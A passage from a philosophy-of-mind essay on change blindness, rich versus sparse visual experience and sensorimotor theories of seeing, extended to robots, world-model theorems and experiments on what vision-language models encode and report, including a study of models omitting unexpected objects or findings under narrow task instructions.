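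A second reviewer objected that the field had not relied on a single yes-or-no question, because many earlier studies had asked several follow-up questions. Cohen and colleagues, for example, asked several in the virtual-reality study. Nartker and colleagues replied that most such questions are open to the same bias, and that people may not want to take back an earlier answer.

### What a correct guess shows

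Someone who says they saw nothing and then picks the correct side has information about the line, but that information may have guided the choice without being part of any experience. The second reviewer compares the results to masked priming, in which a word or picture appears so briefly before another image that people say they didn't see it. They can still guess what it was at better than chance, and many researchers take this as evidence of unconscious processing. Similarly, D.F. could post a letter through a slot whose orientation she said she didn't see.

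Nartker and colleagues think that a deliberate judgement about how something looked is evidence of conscious seeing unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They call this interpretation tentative and secondary to their main claim about sensitivity. That seems right to me, given the data. People may deny seeing something because they are cautious, and unconscious information could produce a correct answer, so both responses are weak evidence of what someone experienced.

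The results also give the rich view only limited support. If people had experienced the green triangle as clearly as the squares they were counting, and remembered it, nearly all of them should have known its colour. Their scores suggest that they experienced the triangle faintly, experienced it and then forgot it, or processed it unconsciously. Only forgotten experience would support the rich view.

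People can also be biased towards saying they saw something. Hakwan Lau and colleagues made patterns in the periphery easier to see, so that people could detect them as well as patterns at the point of gaze. People then said they saw a pattern more often in the periphery, including when there wasn't one. In another experiment, people were more confident in their wrong answers when other patterns crowded the one they were judging. Lau and colleagues suggest that the brain overestimates the quality of its signals, which makes experience seem richer than those signals are.

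Abid doubts that we can learn how something looks to a person from their confidence or their readiness to say yes. A person with their eyes shut can be very confident about what is in front of them without seeing it, and a student who has just read Descartes may lose confidence in everything they see but still see it. Abid thinks the existing experiments don't settle whether people have a more vivid visual experience of the periphery or just believe more about it, which matters for Lau's proposal.

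### Letting people describe what they saw

In most of these experiments, researchers ask about one thing they chose in advance. In 2017 Andrew Haun and three colleagues argued that such narrow questions might make experience look poorer than it is, and proposed letting people describe their experience freely.

A later team showed people photographs for 67 milliseconds each, then a series of other images to cut short any lingering impression. Participants wrote five words about each photograph. The researchers scored each word by how often other people used it for the same photograph compared with different ones. A word like "rainbow" scores highly if four out of ten viewers write it for one picture and almost nobody writes it for any other. Scores were high even after such short glimpses, and the team concluded that people experience specific details as well as the general theme of a scene.

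Hirschhorn and Mudrik tested whether the score measures richness. They repeated the experiment with the original photographs, blurred versions and black-and-white versions, using about 200 people each time, and then ran all three again. The score did not fall when the pictures contained less to experience, as it should have if it measured how much people experience. It was related to how common a word is in English, and some of the words people wrote named things that fitted the scene but weren't in the picture. Someone who glimpses a beach may write "umbrella" because beaches usually have umbrellas.

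A specific word in a report doesn't show that the person experienced a specific object. This is a problem with scoring free reports this way, but it doesn't show that the viewers' experience was sparse. A five-word report also leaves out most of what even a sparse experience might contain.

### What could separate the two views

On the rich view, the letters in all three of Sperling's rows look definite before the tone sounds. On the sparse view, only a few do, and the tone makes others definite. Both views predict that people can report any one row but not the whole card, so researchers can't tell which is right by measuring more precisely how many letters people report.

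Asking people how distinct the letters looked, as well as what they were, might help decide between the two views. It would support the sparse view if an early tone made a letter seem more distinct than it does without a tone, and the rich view if the tone only made the letter easier to name. But people would have to give these ratings from memory, after the tone, so a critic could say that the tone had changed the memory and not the original experience.

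This difficulty affects any test that relies on reports, since people can report only what they have accessed. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* describes a similar conclusion by Morten Overgaard, who argues that the existing data don't demonstrate overflow. In his view, if access means attention or working memory, overflow is possible but very hard to demonstrate.

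Researchers could instead look for brain activity that accompanies experience when both sides agree that someone saw something, then check whether the same activity occurs for the letters nobody asked about. For this to count as evidence, they would need to know that the activity belongs to the experience and not to attention, memory or preparing a report. The two sides disagree about this because defenders of the sparse view count activity linked to access as part of what makes an experience conscious, and Block does not.

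## What follows for theories that require detailed internal models

Theories of seeing differ over how much the brain must represent for a person to experience a detailed room. Reconstructionist theories require the brain to build and keep a detailed model of the whole room. Theories such as Rensink's require only sparse representations, which the brain refreshes as the person looks around. O'Regan and Noë argue that representations do not produce the experience at all.

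The evidence counts most strongly against the first view, because nobody has found a fused picture that builds up across saccades. People do remember a good deal about objects they have looked at, so a defender could say that the model consists of these more abstract memories. But such memories take many fixations to build up, whereas a kitchen looks complete almost at once. They also last longer than the visual experience they are meant to explain. Hollingworth and Henderson's students could still recognise a notepad half an hour after seeing it.

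A theory can require detailed representations without requiring that the detail be stored. A single fixation may produce highly detailed activity for a fraction of a second, and the change blindness experiments do not rule this out.

The second view fits the missed changes and the copying experiments well, but it still has to explain why the unattended parts of a room seem present. The third view offers an explanation for this, but has more trouble with cases where there is no room to look at.

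| | Detailed stored model | Sparse representations, refreshed by looking | Representations do not produce experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a room looks detailed | The brain has stored most of the detail | The brain represents a little and can quickly get more | The person has skilled access to the room |
| Why a viewer misses the moving railing | The old state was lost, or the viewer did not compare it with the new one | The viewer was not attending to the railing | The viewer was not exploring the railing |
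| What happens in a dream | The model runs without input from the eyes | The brain represents a few things at a time | The dreamer wrongly takes there to be a scene to explore |

### From missing detail to no representation

Change blindness can seem to lead directly to the third view:

1. People experience scenes in rich detail.
2. Change blindness shows that the brain has no detailed representation of a scene.
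3. So the experience does not come from a detailed representation.
4. So representations do not produce visual experience.

The second step is doubtful, because people can miss a change to something they have stored. But even if it were true, the fourth step would not follow from the third, which rules out only a detailed representation of the whole scene. A brain might represent a few objects well and the rest of the room as "more things over there, visible on looking". Those sparse representations might still produce the whole experience.

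O'Regan and Noë also argue that no brain process could explain why experience feels like anything. The gap in their argument from change blindness doesn't affect this other argument, but it means change blindness supports their view little more than it supports sparse representations.

### The exchange of 2005

In *Change blindness: past, present, and future* (January 2005), Simons and Rensink used O'Regan and Noë's 2001 paper as an example of researchers concluding too much from missed changes. Noë answered in *What does change blindness teach us about consciousness?*, a letter to the journal. Simons and Rensink quoted its main claims in their reply, *Change blindness, representations, and consciousness* (2005).

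Noë agreed that change blindness does not logically require sparse representations, but he thought that the view without representations "does a better job of explaining" change blindness. He added that detailed internal representations do not, and could not, explain visual consciousness. He also implied in his letter that Simons and Rensink had once inferred a view without representations from change blindness.

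Simons and Rensink deny that they ever gave up the idea that representations underlie conscious experience. They had argued for sparse representations, and Rensink had tried to show how these could support the impression of a full scene.

Simons and Rensink's main argument is based on the changes that people do notice. Most viewers eventually find the moving railing. To notice consciously that it has moved, they have to make conscious use of a representation of where it was. If people missed changes because representations contribute nothing to awareness, they should never consciously notice a change. Simons and Rensink conclude that Noë's view explains the evidence as a whole no better than theirs does.

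This is a good argument against anyone who thinks representations play no part in awareness. O'Regan and Noë may be able to answer it, since they deny only that activity in representations generates the experience of seeing. They could say that the viewer remembers the railing's old position, sees its new one by exploring the scene, and combines the two in thought. That is a fair description of someone who works out that the railing has moved, but a poor one of someone who sees it jump, which seems to be as much a visual experience as seeing its colour. Seeing the jump also depends on some internal state that retains information about the old position.

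The two sides also disagreed about whether Noë's view had predicted change blindness. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) set out the prediction in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*. Because people can explore only one aspect of a scene at a time, they should miss even large changes elsewhere if an experimenter hides the transients.

Simons and Rensink object that both the view and the evidence existed for decades before either became well known, so there is no basis for saying that one predicted the other. But a theory can still imply a result that people already know. The bigger problem for Noë is that Rensink's theory, that people see a change only when they are attending to the thing that changes, implies the same result.

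Simons and Rensink end by asking why some representations lead to consciousness when others do not, a question they think experiments could answer.

### Seeing with no scene to consult

Dreams are a harder test for the third view. Someone dreaming of a crowded street has no street to look at, which is why Revonsuo concluded that the brain alone produces such experiences. Directly stimulating the brain can also produce visual experiences, such as the visual memories in Wilder Penfield's observations.

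O'Regan and Noë give two replies in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. First, a dream can seem like a picture without requiring a picture in the brain, just as seeing red doesn't require red neurons. Second, they doubt that dreams are much like pictures. The writing on a card may be different each time the dreamer looks at it, which suggests to them that the brain cannot keep a scene stable without the outside world.

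The changing card is a real problem for the first kind of theory. If the brain could store a detailed model of a scene, we would expect the writing on the card to stay the same at least from one glance to the next. But the card is not evidence against sparse or unstable representations.

In 2005, O'Regan, Myin and Noë explained why seeing feels more sensory than thinking by two properties of the signals involved. Corporality is how much the signals depend on body movements, and alerting capacity is how strongly sudden changes in them grab a person's attention. Sight has both properties, while remembering has neither. The sense of where one's limbs are has corporality but no alerting capacity, which they think is why people know where their arm is without a distinct sensation of it.

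A dream has neither property in the normal way, because there is no sensory input. O'Regan and colleagues reply that what matters is the person's implicit knowledge that the properties are present, and a dreamer can be mistaken about this. The brain only has to "suppose" that an eye movement would reveal more detail, which should be easier than creating all the detail. The mistake lasts because a sleeper pays little attention to evidence against it. A dreamer who thinks of trying the light switch may realize they are dreaming. O'Regan and colleagues treat mental imagery similarly, as a set of implicit expectations that no object fulfils.

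This fits ordinary dreams better than a remark in the 2001 paper. O'Regan and Noë wrote there that people who dream or hallucinate sense that something unusual is happening because, for example, blinking has no effect, but most dreamers don't sense this.

The 2005 answer explains how a dream could seem detailed without a detailed model behind it. But a state of supposing there is a street to explore, when there isn't one, looks very much like an internal representation. It stands for something the dreamer isn't sensing, and it affects what the dreamer experiences and does in the dream. O'Regan and colleagues also say that being in this state is enough for the experience. That brings them close to the second kind of theory, in which the brain represents little of the detail but does represent that more is available.

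### Whether mastery is a model

O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense. The engineers can work out which button moves which part of the vessel, and which light belongs to which sensor, by pressing buttons and watching what changes.

If the engineers charted how the readings change with each button, the chart would be a model of the vessel, although it would contain no picture of the wreck. O'Regan and Noë think that the brain also keeps a record of the laws it has learned. Over a lifetime it collects sets of contingencies for different things, most of them latent at any given time, much as a missile could store separate programs for following different aircraft. A critic can fairly call this record an internal model. *Predictive processing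 and enactive cognitive science* adds that the sensorimotor theory struggles to explain what happens in people's heads while they exercise their mastery of these contingencies.

O'Regan and Noë answer that mastery is practical knowledge, which few people could put into words. But a brain can contain a model that the person cannot describe.

In *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, Di Paolo (2014) distinguishes two views of mastery. Some see it as "in-the-head", consisting of internal states that represent. Others, such as Hutto and Myin, see it as "not-just-in-the-head" and appeal to know-how that involves no representation. For instance, a climber's grip adjusts to the rock while the hand is on it, and perhaps nothing in the climber represents the rock.

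The second reading makes dreams harder to explain. Know-how that works only in contact with an object need not count as a representation, because nobody uses it when the object is absent. But to explain a dream, O'Regan and colleagues need the dreamer's know-how to work without an object. If it does, it meets the usual description of an internal representation.

### Predicting what a movement would bring

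Seth proposed in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014) that mastery is a model in the brain. On predictive processing theories, the brain contains a generative model, which is a model of how things in the world cause sensory signals. The brain uses it to predict the signals, then reduces the errors in its predictions either by revising the model or by moving the body so that the signals fit. How much an error counts depends on how precise the brain expects it to be, so a clear view of a bird should count for more than a flutter at the edge of sight.

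Seth adds predictions about movements that the person does not make. He leaves the detailed mathematics aside, as Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014), in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, point out, but simple notation is enough for the main idea. If *s* is the sensory signal, *h* its hidden cause in the world and *a* an action, an ordinary generative model gives

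*P*(*s* | *h*),

the probability of each signal given the cause. Seth's model also gives

*P*(*s* | *h*, *a*)

for a wide range of actions, most of which the person never carries out.

For a mug, the predictions vary a great deal with the action. A step to one side would bring the handle into view, and closing the eyes would make the mug disappear. For the afterimage of a camera flash, the prediction is nearly the same wherever the eyes turn, because the afterimage stays at the same place on the retina. Seth calls a model with many varied predictions of this kind counterfactually rich. He thinks this richness makes a thing seem really there, a quality he calls perceptual presence.

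Seth's main test case is synaesthesia, in which one stimulus regularly brings on an additional experience, such as a colour with each letter. The colours can be vivid, but people who have them don't usually take them for part of the world. He suggests the brain has little to learn about how such colours would change with movement. When music makes someone see shapes, for instance, closing or moving the eyes doesn't affect them.

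He sorts experiences by whether they are vivid, whether they seem to belong to the world, and whether the person believes that they do.

| | Vivid | Seems part of the world | Believed to be part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal seeing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary dream | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucid dream (the dreamer knows it is a dream) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hallucination without delusion | Yes | Sometimes | No |
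| Afterimage | Yes | No | No |
| Mental imagery | No | No | No |

On Seth's account, dreams seem real because the dreaming brain uses counterfactually rich models, which it can do without input from the eyes. He can therefore explain dreams more easily than O'Regan and Noë can. He keeps their idea that perceiving involves knowing how movement would change sensory input, but he thinks the brain contains everything needed for the experience at a given moment.

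Seth's proposal could also help the second kind of theory explain how viewers experience the unattended parts of a scene. A viewer's model might predict that a glance to the left would bring a railing into focus, without specifying the railing's exact height. The railing would then seem present, but the viewer could still miss a change in its height.

A brain that predicts how objects would look after each possible movement might not have much less to represent than one that stores a detailed model. If each of 100 objects needed its own prediction for each of 20 movements, the brain would need 2,000 predictions. General rules would reduce the number, since the images of all still objects shift in much the same way when the eyes move. But the theory would then have to explain how detailed the predictions about an object must be for that object to seem present.

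In one of Seth's examples, an ellipse looks like an ellipse when drawn on its own, but like a circle when the rest of the drawing puts it in perspective. Seth attributes this change to a richer set of predictions. Di Paolo also objects that the shape looks different but no more present than before, since both figures are equally there on the page. The link between richer predictions and presence therefore needs more explanation.

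Di Paolo also thinks that presence must depend partly on the world itself. A person walking up a slope has a real tendency to move downhill, whether or not they are sensitive to it, and he thinks a skilled walker has a better grasp of such possibilities. He concludes that the richness of a model may affect presence but can't fully determine it. Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar, in *Perceptual presence enacted*, go further and question whether an account of presence needs representations at all.

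Di Paolo is surely right that a brain has to learn its predictions from contact with the world. But dreams seem real even though the dreamer had that contact only before the dream. This suggests that the sense of presence doesn't require constant contact with the world.

Seth says that how to test for counterfactual predictions is an open question. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* reports that such predictions affect what people say they see when a changing pattern shown to one eye suppresses an image shown to the other. This supports the general idea that expectations about action matter to vision, but it is far from showing that a richer set of predictions makes an object seem more real.

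### What a neural correlate would have to match

Many neuroscientists look for the neural correlate of a visual experience in brain activity that represents what the person experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers defines a neural correlate for content as a minimal neural system such that, under suitable conditions, whatever it represents is also represented in consciousness. Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, call this idea the matching-content doctrine and reject it.

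Their main example is binocular rivalry. If one eye is shown a butterfly and the other a sunburst, people usually see the two images alternate, although the light reaching their eyes stays the same. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report which image they saw and recorded from single neurons. In a motion area, 22 per cent of the neurons followed the monkey's report, and half of these fired when the direction they normally respond to was the one the monkey did not see. In parts of the temporal lobe that respond to objects, about 90 per cent of the neurons fired only when the monkey reported, or was about to report, seeing their preferred image.

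Noë and Thompson accept that the neurons in the temporal lobe agree with the experience, but deny that they match it. A photograph of birds crossing a blue sky agrees with the words "several birds are flying across a blue sky", but it also shows a particular shade of blue and arrangement of birds, which the words leave out. Similarly, a neuron may respond to a butterfly, while the monkey sees the butterfly against a background and at a certain place relative to its own body.

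This is a good reason not to treat a single neuron's response as the content of an experience. It is a weaker reason to deny that any larger group of neurons could have that content. Noë and Thompson argue that neurons do not experience the world from a point of view. But a group of neurons might represent where the butterfly is in relation to the monkey without having a point of view of its own, just as a car's navigation system can represent the distance to the next turning. *Have Noe and Thompson cast doubt on the neural correlates of consciousness* rejects all of their arguments. In each one, they claim that the doctrine implies something false, and the commentary holds that either the doctrine does not imply it or it is not false.

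Noë's idea that people experience unattended detail as accessible poses a separate problem for the search for neural correlates of experience. If someone looks at a shelf of a hundred books and experiences most of the titles only as available to read, no brain state has to encode those titles. A researcher who looked for brain activity that matched all hundred titles and found none would have no reason to conclude that the experience was an illusion or that its correlate lay elsewhere.

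The researcher could still look for activity that represents the titles as within reach of a glance. Such activity would match the experience as Noë describes it, and Seth's predictions are one candidate. So the idea of accessible detail changes what a neural correlate has to contain, but does not show that there isn't one. To show that, Noë and Thompson would need the stronger claim that exploring the world is itself part of the experience, which dreams make hard to defend.

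### Too much detail for the prefrontal cortex

Kozuch (2024), in *An embarrassment of richnesses*, takes the detail in experience much more literally. He uses it to argue against theories that place the content of visual experience in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which supports planning and working memory. His argument has four steps:

1. If the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, it must represent everything a person visually experiences at a given moment.
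2. Visual experience contains many shapes and colours across the visual field, fine detail at the centre, and brightness or colour in every part.
3. The prefrontal cortex represents far less than that.
4. So it does not supply the content of visual experience.

In the third step, Kozuch reviews what the prefrontal cortex does. People can usually keep track of four or five objects at once, or up to eight if they are far apart. Visual working memory is about as limited, though it can hold up to 24 items in special displays where the items form a pattern. The prefrontal cortex also helps people judge how well they are seeing, but it would be odd if it made a separate judgement about every patch of wall.

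Kozuch considers whether summary statistics could fill the gap. He argues that someone who represents a group of circles only by their average size should experience all the circles as the same size, which is not how a varied group looks. This works against a summary that contains only an average, but one that also included the range of sizes could represent the circles as varied without giving each one a size. Kozuch's better point is that the evidence so far shows people forming one summary at a time, of a feature that matters to their task. For summaries to account for a whole visual field, people would have to form many at once, without attention.

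Kozuch also doubts that the prefrontal cortex stores the contents of working memory. The main theories place them further back in the brain, in the visual cortex or partly in the parietal cortex. He applies the reasoning behind the outside memory: it would be wasteful for the prefrontal cortex to copy everything in the visual areas when it can use the representations already there. The prefrontal cortex might still be necessary for making those representations conscious, and his argument is not directed against theories that give it this role.

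Change blindness is an obvious challenge to the second step. Kozuch replies that people who miss a change may still experience all the colours, shapes and movement, and fail only to register that something is changing. Similarly, he argues that in inattentional blindness, viewers who miss the gorilla may see a black moving shape without seeing it as a gorilla. He even applies this reply to the people who failed to notice that the edges of a virtual scene had turned grey.

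These readings are possible, and Kozuch claims only that the experiments are consistent with rich experience. His positive evidence for richness is that researchers widely agree that experience seems rich when they reflect on it. But defenders of the sparse view accept this and still deny that experience is rich. Kozuch accepts that further analysis of the experiments could support the sparse view, and he calls his conclusion tentative.

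The first step depends on a version of the matching doctrine. Someone who accepts Noë's account of accessible detail could agree that a shelf looks detailed but deny that any part of the brain has to represent all the detail. The prefrontal cortex might then represent that the detail is available while the visual areas supply it on demand. So Kozuch has to defend both the claim that experience is rich and the claim that its neural basis must match it.

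Either claim will be hard to settle with experiments on the brain. Researchers usually rule out a brain area as a neural correlate of consciousness by showing that people don't report what it represents. Kozuch (2015), in *The Received Method for Ruling Out Brain Areas from Being NCC*, points out that people would also fail to report an experience they couldn't access. Schlicht, in *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically*, likewise doubts that researchers will ever obtain the right kind of correlations, because they must first decide a conceptual question, in this case whether experience requires access.

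## Whether an AI's experience would need internal representations

The debate over human vision mixes two questions that are easier to separate for machines. The first is what a system must contain to act well, for instance to find a mug and pick it up. Engineers can work on this by building robots, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The second is what a system would need to have an experience with a particular content, such as seeing a red mug on a desk.

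Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, since a person can act on something they say they don't see, as the patient D.F. does. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, so the second question has to be conditional. If an AI did have experiences, would it need internal representations to have them?

### Robots that consult the world

In the traditional approach to AI, a robot's perception system describes the surroundings as a set of named objects and their relations, and a central program reasons about the description. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that robots could mostly do without this, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. O'Regan proposed his outside memory two years later, and he and Noë mention that similar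 ideas had proved useful in Brooks's work. Brooks was trying to build working robots, however, and did not set out to explain experience.

His first robot, Allen, found its way around with sonar. Its lowest layer of control treated every echo as a force that pushed the robot away from the obstacle and weakened with the square of the distance. If *d* is the distance to an obstacle and **u** the direction pointing away from it, the total push is

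**F** = Σ **u**/*d*².

Suppose Allen has a wall one metre to its left and a chair two metres to its right. The wall pushes it right with a strength of 1 and the chair pushes it left with a strength of ¼, so it moves right. The two forces balance when it is 1.5 metres from each. It keeps no record of the wall or the chair, because the next echoes provide everything it needs.

Two of Brooks's other robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars, each with four sensors that could signal only yes or no. Their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer steered them toward moving objects and a lower layer stopped them when something was too close, so they chased things without hitting them. No part of the program specified keeping a distance as a goal, though an onlooker might have thought the robots were trying to do so.

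These robots did have some internal states. Brooks himself describes the forces as Allen's internal representation. Allen's top layer also picked a distant place to head for and tracked the robot's progress from the movement of its wheels. Allen had to store the heading because it could not work out from the current echoes which place it had picked.

Brooks, who published "Intelligence without representation" in 1991, objected to explicit representations of goals and to a complete, objective description of the surroundings. Critics thought he rejected all representations. A later history of the idea, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world".

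### What an agent needs in order to reach many goals

Brooks's robots each did a few fixed things, but an agent that can pursue many different multi-step goals needs a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone can work out how such an agent's environment behaves by watching its choices.

The agent's environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent can take various actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Each goal it receives is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the fridge", or a choice between two such sequences.

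Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An experimenter gives it a goal, which it achieves if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most six times in ten pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door opens more than six times. The door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times, so a competent robot presses red. If the experimenter changes the number from six to seven, the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot should press green. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. A robot that keeps choosing well on such goals must have that information in some form.

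In general, let *P* be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state, and *P̂* the estimate from the agent's choices. Let *n* be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the sticky door example, with an agent whose failure rate is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.10 of the truth if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and within about 0.03 if it can handle 501. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information.

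The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that it sees the complete state of the environment at every step. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to environments the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, his proof requires a failure rate below one half.

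Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke one of the assumptions, using a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Tom and Jerry were closer to this kind of agent, since they reacted to whatever their sensors detected and nobody could give them a new goal. The theorem is therefore consistent with what Brooks's robots did, but it conflicts with the hope that robots could become generally capable without learning how the world works.

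### A world model is not a picture of the scene

The experimenter learns how often the door opens when pushed, not whether it is open now. An agent could know the first and look to find out the second, so the theorem doesn't show that internal models must replace outside memory. In the original theorem, the agent also sees everything at every step, so it never needs information about something out of view, which is the need an outside memory is supposed to meet.

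The knowledge the agent needs is close to what O'Regan and Noë call mastery. The theorem is about the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. Seth's model of sensory signals has a similar form. Someone who thinks perceivers look things up in the world can accept that perceivers need to know what their actions would bring about.

The term "world model" causes some of the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use it for several kinds of system, including models that generate video and models that predict the results of actions, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues likewise say that an agent that has a limited horizon or sometimes fails may need only a fairly sparse model that leaves out rare events.

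The agent "contains" a model only in a weak sense. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices determine the probabilities, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, although no entry in it would stand for the door. In practice, no one could build such a table for a rich environment, so a capable agent probably has something more compact.

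### How a vision-language model holds a picture

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, normally processes a picture in two stages. First, an encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. The language part then processes these lists together with the words of the question and stores the results, which it uses again as it produces each word of the answer.

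Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe conversion into units called tokens as the usual method for handling images, sound and even a robot's actions. The stored results exist before the model begins its answer. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, made use of this by training small classifiers on the internal states of four models. The states at the image's position best indicated whether a model had recognised what was in the picture.

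A model that rereads its stored encoding of an image gets no new information from the world. Suppose someone photographs a mug on a desk, gives the photograph to a model and then moves the mug. The encoding will still show the mug in its old place, however often the model rereads it. If the encoder lost the detail of the writing on the mug, rereading won't recover it.

To get more detail, the system has to encode something new. Some systems can crop or enlarge part of the picture and encode the result. The picture file then serves as an outside memory for the picture's details, but it is as out of date as the first encoding. To find out where the mug is now, the system needs a new picture, for instance from a camera it can move, just as O'Regan's person at the desk gets a new view with every glance.

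In one respect, these models fit the reconstructionist view of seeing better than people do. A person's detailed impression of a scene soon fades, but a model can keep its encoding of a whole picture while it answers questions about it. Given a picture and an altered copy, it can hold both encodings at once. It may still miss the difference if the encoder left out the relevant detail or the model never compared the two.

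### Information that does not reach the answer

Models don't always use what they store. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three fairly small models pairs of pictures, one normal and one edited so that the right answer changed. In one pair, the ostrich had two legs in the normal picture and three in the edited one. The smallest model answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures but only six of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it gave the same answer after the edit.

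The researchers trained classifiers to read the count each question asked for, such as the number of legs, from each layer of the models. In about half of the cases where the smallest model wrongly gave the familiar number, a classifier at some intermediate layer favoured the correct one. For a larger model, the figure was 62.5 per cent.

A classifier can pick up information that the rest of the model never uses, so this doesn't show that the three legs affected anything else in the model. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the smallest model on the normal picture and, at one layer at a time, replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from the edited picture. Replacing it in the middle layers had little effect, but replacing it in the late layers moved the model toward the correct number for the edited picture. Information about the third leg was often present earlier, but it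 influenced the answer mostly near the end, where the familiar number tended to have more influence.

A correct answer can also depend less on the picture than it seems to. In another test, Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures in steps until no outlines were recognisable. On one set of questions, about half of the answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90 per cent of those were right. The models could presumably answer many of these questions from what such pictures usually contain, as a person who glimpses a beach may write "umbrella".

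Vo and colleagues found another reason why a wrong answer reveals little about what a model has taken in. One model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong answer when asked where the moth came from. As with people who miss a change, researchers need to know which step went wrong before they can conclude anything about what the system represents.

### Counting ribs and leaving out the star

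Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, adapted the gorilla experiment for AI models. He added either a faint disc or a yellow star to the left or right lung in 12 chest images, which gave 48 pictures. In June 2026 he showed them to two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. He asked each model either to count the pairs of ribs carefully or to describe everything it saw, including anything unexpected or artificial. Two other language model runs judged whether each answer mentioned the added object.

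| Added object | Reported while counting ribs | Reported when describing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0–70% | 67–96% |
| Star | 0–54% | 79–96% |

The ranges cover the four models. Both OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, left out the disc and the star every time they were counting. The Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported the star about half the time.

Shin also used pictures with nothing added, to check that the models weren't just inclined to report strange objects. No model reported one in these pictures while counting. When describing everything, GPT-4o wrongly reported an artificial object in 36 per cent of them and the Anthropic models in up to 18 per cent. All four models still did much better than chance at telling pictures with an added object from those without, with a *d*′ between 1.38 and 2.32.

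Two scenes in the picture set appeared twice by mistake, and two of the 12 images were not X-rays but a labelled drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. Leaving these out did not change the direction of any comparison. A bigger problem is that the instruction to describe everything also included a request to look for something artificial, so the two instructions differed in more than how much the models had to attend to.

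Shin ran a similar test with text instead of pictures, which helps to explain the result. He gave the same four models written descriptions of scans that mentioned both a lung nodule and something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the dangerous finding between 8 and 53 per cent of the time when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, but almost always when asked for all significant findings. Because the finding was written in the prompt, they could not have left it out by overlooking it in an image.

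The omissions seem to depend largely on how long an answer the model infers is wanted. When Shin added one narrow question about the nodule to a neutral request for a report, the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189, and almost no answers mentioned the dangerous finding. With more questions about the nodule, the answers grew longer and the Anthropic models began to mention the finding again. Among three stronger models that he tested only on text, GPT-5 never mentioned it in a usable answer to a narrow request. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83 per cent of its answers, and once wrote that it could not ethically ignore the finding.

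### Why the omission shows neither blindness nor experience

Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by noting that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction. This is a fair defence of comparing the behaviours. But the experimenters in the gorilla study asked viewers afterwards whether they had noticed anything, while nobody asked the models in the rib test a second question after they gave their count. A count alone doesn't show whether a viewer or a model noticed anything else.

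The two tests would still differ if the models were questioned afterwards. A viewer has to rely on memory because the film is over, whereas a model that still has the encoding can re-read it with the new question in mind. If an experimenter deleted the picture and its encoding after the count, the model would have only what it had preserved while processing the question and its own answer, which is closer to the viewer's situation.

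A model that doesn't mention the star may still have encoded it, since Zhou and colleagues' results show that information can be present in a model without influencing its answer. If a model does mention the star, it must have processed something about it, but a smoke detector also processes something about smoke, so this doesn't show that the model experienced the star. Vision-language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing how people describe what they see, so they would use the same words whether or not they experienced anything.

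Human reports are also imperfect evidence, since some people are reluctant to say they noticed something. But researchers assume that people have experiences, and use reports to find out which ones. Whether a machine has experiences at all is still in dispute. Shin draws no conclusion about experience, and describes the gap as one between what a model reports and what it can report.

### What a missile would need in order to see

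O'Regan and Noë's example of a missile that tracks an aircraft is a useful test of their view. If the missile turns three degrees to the left, the image of a distant, motionless aircraft shifts three degrees to the right. If the image shifts five degrees instead, the aircraft's movement must have caused the other two, and the missile has to correct its course.

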